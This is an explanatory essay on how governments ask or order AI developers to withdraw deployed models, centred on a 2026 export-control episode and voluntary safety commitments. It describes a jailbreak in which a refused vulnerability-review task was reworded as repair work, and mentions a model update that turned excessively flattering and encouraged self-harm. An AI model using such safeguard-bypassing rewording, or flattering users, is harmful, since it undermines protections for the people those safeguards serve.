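# Voluntary Cooperation or Binding Duty: How Governments Get AI Developers to Withdraw a Model

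## What a withdrawal request is and what developers have promised

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer general-purpose AI models to hundreds of millions of people, and testing before release does not catch every danger. A government that believes a model already in use is dangerous can ask or order the company that built it to take it offline. At first, governments mostly relied on public safety promises that no law made enforceable. The White House collected such promises in 2023 from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the British and South Korean governments did the same in 2024.

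*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous systems from escalators to AI agents, describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The next month, a bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress. People now disagree about whether governments should keep asking developers to withdraw models or need a law that lets them require it, and the answer depends partly on what developers have already promised.

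### Asking and ordering

Withdrawal here means ending or suspending access to a model already available to users, either for everyone or for a defined group. In a withdrawal request, a government asks a developer to do this, and the developer may legally refuse. A withdrawal order carries a legal penalty for refusal.

Suppose an invented company, Tarn, runs a popular model, and a government laboratory finds a jailbreak for it, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. The jailbroken model writes working attack code against the controllers of water-treatment plants. If the government makes a request, a minister phones Tarn's chief executive, sends over the laboratory's findings and asks Tarn to take the model offline by evening. Tarn may agree, reply that three rival models write the same code, offer to block questions about water-plant controllers, or refuse, and the minister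 cannot fine it for refusing. An order would require the same work from Tarn's engineers, but the minister would sign a document that cites a statute and sets a deadline and a daily fine. Tarn could still argue and go to court, but unless a judge suspended the order, the fine would keep growing for as long as the model stayed online.

A government may call something a "request" when it is really an order. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a provider withdraw a general-purpose model, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine, so this is an order in the sense used here. A South Korean statute likewise obliges a company to obey a "request" for emergency shutdown unless it has good cause not to. A company may also treat a refusable request as an order if it expects an order or a new rule to follow a refusal (the background threat). OpenAI delayed the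 release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request in the same month as the Anthropic order. Perez describes the company as complying under protest, though the request rested only on voluntary agreements. Delaying a release is not a withdrawal, but the case suggests how hard it can be to tell whether a company is complying willingly or out of caution.

### Taking a hosted model offline

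A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so they can cut off access. The developer starts by removing the model from its own chat app and setting its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to the model) to reject those prompts.

Developers also supply their models through resellers. At launch, Amazon's cloud customers could use Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 case, through Amazon Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Amazon advertised that Bedrock keeps customers' data within Amazon's cloud, so a developer that closes its own API probably still needs Amazon to cut off access through Bedrock. GitHub, a platform for programmers, had put the same model into its coding assistant Copilot, which people use in Visual Studio, JetBrains, Xcode and on their phones. It suspended the model across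 all of these on 12 June, the day of Anthropic's announcement (GitHub, 2026).

Customers need a fallback when a model is withdrawn. GitHub left all its other Claude models running, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) assured users that every model except the two would stay available. Switching to an older model is easy for someone who wants help with code but harder for a hospital or a utility that has built a product around the newer one. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for handling AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release, therefore advise developers to arrange fallbacks in advance, write the right to restrict access into customer contracts, and contact safety-critical customers first. They warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and in some industries lead to deaths. In their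 real examples, which are milder, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. They also worry that companies grow less willing to pull a model as dependence on it grows. If they are right, a request will meet less resistance in a model's first week than in its second year.

Full withdrawal is the most severe of several restrictions a developer can impose. A developer can also suspend particular users, limit access to an approved list, or cap the number of prompts per hour. It can disable one capability, such as web browsing or fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task), or filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models already in operation, describes a similar range of steps, from throttling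 through suspending a customer and retiring a model version to closing the platform. It cites Anthropic's usage policy as an example of written rules for escalating from one step to the next. Companies do use the smaller steps separately. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to real incidents, has one category for disabling a system or feature and another for limits on use and access.

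The step needed depends on whether the developer can separate the dangerous use from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical incidents. In one, automated agents built on a model run a destabilisation campaign against a small country, and the developer brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers use another company's leaked model to write prompts that get past the developer's filters faster than engineers can patch them, and the developer's model gives out a method for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access for its approved customers, but removes the model for everybody because it concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts.

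A developer can respond to a request by offering one of the smaller steps, but it can respond to an order that way only if the order allows it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

None of this works on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a host loses its controls, from rate limits to discontinuing the model, over every downloaded copy. Whoever holds a copy can also remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

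*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working.

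A legal penalty does not change this. A government can ask or order Hugging Face to delist a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats delisting as a real barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or rehosted. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and doubts that a state could prove to other states that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the remaining points of control as mainly the distribution platforms and the businesses that run the copies. An order could compel intermediaries that might refuse a request, but only within the issuing government's jurisdiction. For the developer, the choice between a request and an order matters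 mostly when the model is hosted.

### What the companies signed

The leading developers did not promise in either the 2023 or the 2024 text to withdraw a dangerous model when a government asks, though talk of a "kill switch" has helped spread the idea that they did.

Seven companies accepted the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives these dates and scores the sixteen companies on how far they had fulfilled the commitments.

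The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Most concern the period before release or the company's general conduct, including adversarial testing, protection of unreleased weights, labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what a model can do, and research on social risks. The second commitment is the main one that involves governments. Under it, the companies undertake to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to engage closely with them "as appropriate". The text does not contain the words "withdraw", "recall", "suspend" or "shut down".

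To address problems that surface after release, the companies promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. According to the White House's fact sheet for the September round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the purpose of such reporting is to find problems and fix them quickly. A company could fully keep this promise to fix problems while declining to take a model down. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 testable items, each a verbatim excerpt, and none concerns taking a model offline.

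The promises were also narrow in scope. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September signatories, the benchmark was each company's own most advanced model. The signatories meant the promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The September fact sheet calls them a "bridge to government action", which makes it hard to claim later that they were meant to replace it.

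The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, go further. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen signatories, including most of the big American developers, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

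Under paragraph II of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; archived by AGORA), each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Under paragraph IV, it describes what it will do if a model reaches those thresholds, and "in the extreme" it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk back below them.

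It is unclear from the text whether "deploy" covers a model that has already been released. Paragraph I calls for risk assessment across a model's whole life, and paragraph IV is not limited to unreleased models, so a signatory that finds its live model exceeds the risk threshold has arguably pledged to stop offering it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, seems to have read it that way. In the UK press release, he welcomed the companies' commitments to "halt their models where they present extreme risks".

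Even on that generous reading, the company sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk exceeds it. A government's contrary finding is only more evidence for the company to consider. The other references to governments are weaker. Companies should share some non-public details with their home governments, and under paragraph VIII they explain how, "if at all", governments are involved in assessing the risks. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the thresholds clause gives the British government, which co-hosted the summit, no particular say over an American company's model. No paragraph obliges a signatory to act on a request from anyone.

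Press coverage was less precise and used the term "kill switch", which suggests a switch that someone outside the company can operate. In the Fortune article *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, Sloan (2024) used the term for a policy of halting development past certain risk thresholds, but added that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. A news story on AccessWDUN described companies as obliged to "hit the kill switch" in extreme cases.

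The safety frameworks that companies publish voluntarily add little on this point. In the versions Perez surveyed, Google DeepMind's framework has no provision for stopping a deployed model, and Anthropic says in its framework that it is ready to consider pausing deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that mentions "full market removal" as a last resort, but faults it for not specifying what would trigger removal, which again leaves the decision to the company.

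The newest pledge did not close the gap either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September 2026 that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Perez found no provision in the accord for halting a model, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

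Under a 2026 executive order, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that officials planned to show it only to a select group of companies. A developer could have agreed in that framework to withdraw a model on request, but outsiders cannot check.

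## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of these promises helped US officials in June 2026, when they wanted Anthropic to take a model offline within hours. They first asked the company to do it. When that failed, they used an export control, a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before making an item or technology available to foreign countries or persons.

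### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. The public could use Fable 5, which is protected by classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them so cautiously that they also blocked many harmless questions about software security.

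Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The company itself claims it had explicit approval, Axios' *They screwed us* reported.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were nonetheless poor. Anthropic had been giving an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the government asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company and that it quickly did. The White House says it threatened export controls over the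 matter, while Anthropic's side says it acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy and Bessent spoke the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, and that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic of the jailbreak. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

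Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. This makes a purely commercial motive for its warning less likely. It was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The White House had the NSA check the findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

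Officials then spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying and failing to get Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still online.

The demand gained legal force at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Lutnick cited laws against foreign military-intelligence use of American technology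 but did not explain why he was applying them to these two models. Anthropic had resisted a morning of persuasion and missed a deadline, but it complied with the letter in under five hours, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies Lutnick's letter as an "is informed" letter. He could act this fast because such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking.

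### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick did not bar Americans from using the models. But under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a Canadian engineer in Seattle still counted as a foreign person, as did Anthropic's own foreign employees.

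*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the full removal as Anthropic's choice. That is formally correct, because the company could have kept serving anyone whose citizenship it could prove, but doing so would have required building a passport check for a product with hundreds of millions of users in one evening, with criminal penalties for mistakes.

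A rule about nationality is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American can type the same prompts as a foreigner. It better fits a worry about foreign access, and Albergotti reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The officials may instead have used the quickest power they had. Sources told Axios that the government had hastily used a broad measure where it needed a precise one.

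### Did Anthropic refuse?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that the government "reluctantly" issued the control after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and denied any link to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. He was probably passing on what others had told him, since the post begins by mentioning conversations with people inside and outside government.

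A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave Axios a similar account, saying Anthropic first took the position that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. In its statement that Friday, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and called the matter a misunderstanding.

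These accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Anthropic does not deny having argued that the jailbreak was minor, and it kept the models online past the deadline, so it did decline to withdraw them when asked. The two sides disagree about whether it also declined to fix the flaw and how much time it had. The official who spoke to Axios described hours of talks early on Friday. The company's sources said the warning was unexpected and that Amodei spoke with the administration after the company had learned that export rules were coming. Anthropic had most of a day to respond according to the first version, but 90 minutes according to the second. Both versions come from unnamed people with a stake in the matter.

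On the shorter timetable, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw was in effect a demand to withdraw. The eventual fix was a newly trained classifier, and the company needed about two weeks of work with the government and Amazon before Fable returned.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She has said that Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked several models to review code for security problems. Some of it was open-source code with publicly known flaws, and some was new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused, but it complied when they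 reworded the task as ordinary repair work. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris does not regard this as a bypass. She argues that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that cannot help with this is less useful for defence. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model.

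In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not have got from a model already on the market.

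The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, though it comes from the company and an expert it approached. More than 120 security and technology professionals also asked the government to lift the controls, in an open letter described in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. But Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is evidence of how much defenders valued the models but offers little evidence about the flaw.

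The government's case is harder to assess because officials published so little of it. The NSA reportedly concluded that users could get past the guardrails, but that does not establish how much they would gain by doing so. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious almost by definition if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This suggests a better argument than Sacks's. If researchers found a narrow way past the safeguards within two days of launch, others might soon find a broad one, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was far more dangerous than anything behind GPT-5.5's. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak at some point, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. By 30 June it had none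 on record for Fable, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch.

### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original controls. Mythos 5, the model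 with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could vet its users one organisation at a time but could not vet the general public.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after about eighteen days offline. It had been on the market for less than four days before it went offline. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer.

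According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick gave three commitments by Anthropic as the reason for lifting the controls: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. No statute obliges Anthropic to keep them, but unlike with its promises of 2023 and 2024, the company knows what may happen if it breaks them.

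In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic commits to giving government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning staff to work with the evaluators. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. It wants all frontier developers to meet a common voluntary standard, and would like such rules eventually to be written into law.

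The company also added a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, at least for this technique, but right that a fix would have drawbacks for defenders.

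Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that its Secretary had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's finding would presumably score very low on the first measure. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastating effect against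 power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately. It does not promise to withdraw the model even then, and its commitments to the government contain no such promise. Officials who want another withdrawal will have to persuade the company or send another letter.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the government asked a second company, OpenAI, to limit a model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

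OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It gave 20 partners access, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving it "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the limited preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

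CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source said the company had the government's green light, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official objected to the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and cited an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. On this view, companies alone decide whether to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

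The official was right that OpenAI could legally have refused, but the company decided less than two weeks after the government had shut down its main competitor's best models. One person familiar with the Anthropic order called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not defy the White House after it. An administration official said openly that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government.

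Some evidence also suggests that the order mattered less than this implies. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and officials had already previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities. A company that wanted good relations with its government might have accepted a two-week delay anyway. OpenAI said that a limited preview was the quickest way to a broad release, which is equally consistent with fear of an order and with willingness to cooperate.

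### What two cases can show

In the two cases, developers refused one request, obeyed one order, and obeyed another request under the implied threat of a similar order. The Friday of the Anthropic case is the most informative part because so little changed that day. The company, the model and the alleged flaw were the same at 1 p.m. and at 10 p.m., and Lutnick's letter contained no new evidence that might have changed Amodei's mind. Anthropic still disagreed when it complied, so its change of course is hard to explain except by the legal penalty.

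The failure of this request does not show that requests fail in general. Officials made it in a hurry, without written evidence, to a company they were already at odds with, and asked it to withdraw a flagship product in its first week. Anthropic says it acted quickly a few weeks earlier when the government asked it to cut off a single customer. It might have agreed to a narrower restriction on Fable, or to a full withdrawal if officials had shown it a more serious flaw.

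We can learn little about withdrawal from OpenAI's case, because GPT-5.6 was not yet on general release. Delaying a launch postpones a company's income, but nobody has yet built a product on the model or relies on it for work. The case also cannot show how developers behave without the threat of an order, because the order against Anthropic was still fully in force when OpenAI agreed. And with two companies dealing with one administration in a single month, we cannot separate the effect of legal force from those of personality, timing and the quality of the evidence.

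## The case for voluntary cooperation

In September 2026, three months after Anthropic declined a request to withdraw Fable 5, President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. That September, he and the heads of six developers signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which contains no provision for halting a model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

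Some people defend voluntary cooperation because they think officials and companies who trust each other will handle a dangerous model better than they would under a statute. Others defend it because they think companies will agree to requests when they expect something worse if they refuse. The two arguments often appear together, but they rest on different evidence.

### What developers know and what they share

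The president based his own argument on expertise, telling reporters that models are "very complex" and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". In a decision about withdrawal, a government laboratory can establish that a jailbreak works, but the developer has the usage logs that may show whether anyone else has found it. The developer's engineers are also best placed to judge whether they can block the technique without taking the model down.

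Officials might struggle to keep up with new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a policy analyst who counted six model releases within three months, and they call it an open question whether CAISI could review that many.

But a developer may know about a problem and fail to act on it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Expertise is a good reason to let the developer diagnose a problem, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone what to do, because the developer also bears the cost of a withdrawal.

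Supporters also expect companies that trust officials to warn them sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that voluntary notice and review before release may help officials detect flaws and potential for abuse earlier. It adds that the arrangement will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials review too few models, or the review is too short.

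Amazon passed on its warning about Fable 5 informally, by phone. A company that expects a penalty in response will probably have its lawyers read such a warning first. But the government imposed export controls the next day, which may have weakened the case for voluntary cooperation, because a developer thinking of reporting a flaw in its own model now has to consider that response.

### Definitions that go stale

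A withdrawal statute would have to define which models it covers and what counts as dangerous. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, argues that technology changes faster than Congress and overwhelmed agencies can respond. He prefers "soft law", meaning "informal, iterative, experimental, and collaborative solutions". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which wonder gives way to fear and then to legislation. He thinks such laws protect established companies and replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". He therefore opposes special AI statutes, though he does not necessarily support informal requests.

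House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, according to Duball. Voluntary commitments are easier to revise than binding rules. The AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) allows signatories to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly.

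This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but a less persuasive one against a statute that requires an agency to set and update the thresholds.

A legal duty could also bring lawyers into an emergency. Suppose officials phone Tarn, the invented company whose model writes attack code against water plants. Its engineers can ask what the laboratory found, admit that they are unsure, and propose a filter. If officials serve an order instead, Tarn's lawyers will ask whether the model meets the statutory definition and whether the engineers' emails could hurt the company in court. This worry is plausible, but the June case does not support it, because Anthropic acted on the order and not on the request.

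### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration tried to turn these ideas into a standing procedure. It planned to sign an executive order in May 2026 but canceled about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing.

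The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

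Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, directs officials to develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The section also directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

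All of this happens before general release, and the order includes no request for developers to withdraw models already in use. It would help with withdrawal only indirectly. If officials find a flaw during the 30 days, the developer can fix it before anyone depends on the model. If they find one later, they will at least know whom to contact at the developer.

Section 3(c) is the passage that supporters cite most. It reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This stops officials from using section 3 as a source of licensing power but does not limit any other source, although a White House official later cited the order as though it forbade licensing. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority the law already gives each department, and under section 5(c) a company cannot sue the government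 for breaking the order. The export controls that affected Anthropic ten days later therefore probably did not violate the order, even if they surprised anyone who had read section 3(c) as a promise.

Officials had until 1 August to complete the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would use them. The White House presented the framework on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to it.

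Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration then review the models, which stay in high-security environments that log access in detail. Even the developer's employees have limited use of them during the review. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

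The framework's text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had already filed by then, seeking information about the framework, its legal basis and the participating companies.

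### Why officials prefer to ask

Officials have their own reasons to prefer informal cooperation. A federal agency that wants a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, and a court may still strike the rule down. Brito (2014) writes that agencies often use guidance and other informal statements to avoid review within the executive branch and other checks on their power.

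The financial crisis of 2008 is a well-studied precedent. In *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?*, Davidoff (2008) summarises his work with David Zaring on what they call "regulation by deal". In their account, a government team led by investment bankers pushed its statutory authority to the limit by improvising a series of deals. *Transactional Administration* (2018), a later article on government dealmaking, calls the crisis deals "a form of necessary regulatory arbitrage". The deals let the government avoid its duties to take public comments and to compensate owners whose property it takes, as well as the rules that protect shareholders.

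Davidoff admits that the result was not very coherent. Incoherence may be acceptable when banks are failing and officials have a weekend to act, but it is harder to justify in the AI framework, a standing procedure that officials had two months to write.

The administration also had no statute authorizing mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that setting up such licensing without one would have been unlawful, and that courts would have blocked any attempt at once. If so, the president gave up very little in section 3(c).

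Informality also keeps disputes out of court and out of public view. When a company agrees to a request, there is no order for it to challenge. Álvarez Ugarte (2026) notes in *Ruling by bullying* that when officials threaten internet companies with regulation, they often do so in informal, private communications. Outsiders then have trouble finding out what officials demanded, let alone whether they had good grounds. Had the government issued a formal rule, it would have had to publish it, and Protect Democracy would not have needed to sue for it.

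### Why developers prefer requests

A developer that obeys an order helps establish that the government can issue one. If it agrees to a request instead, it can treat the episode as an exception, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June.

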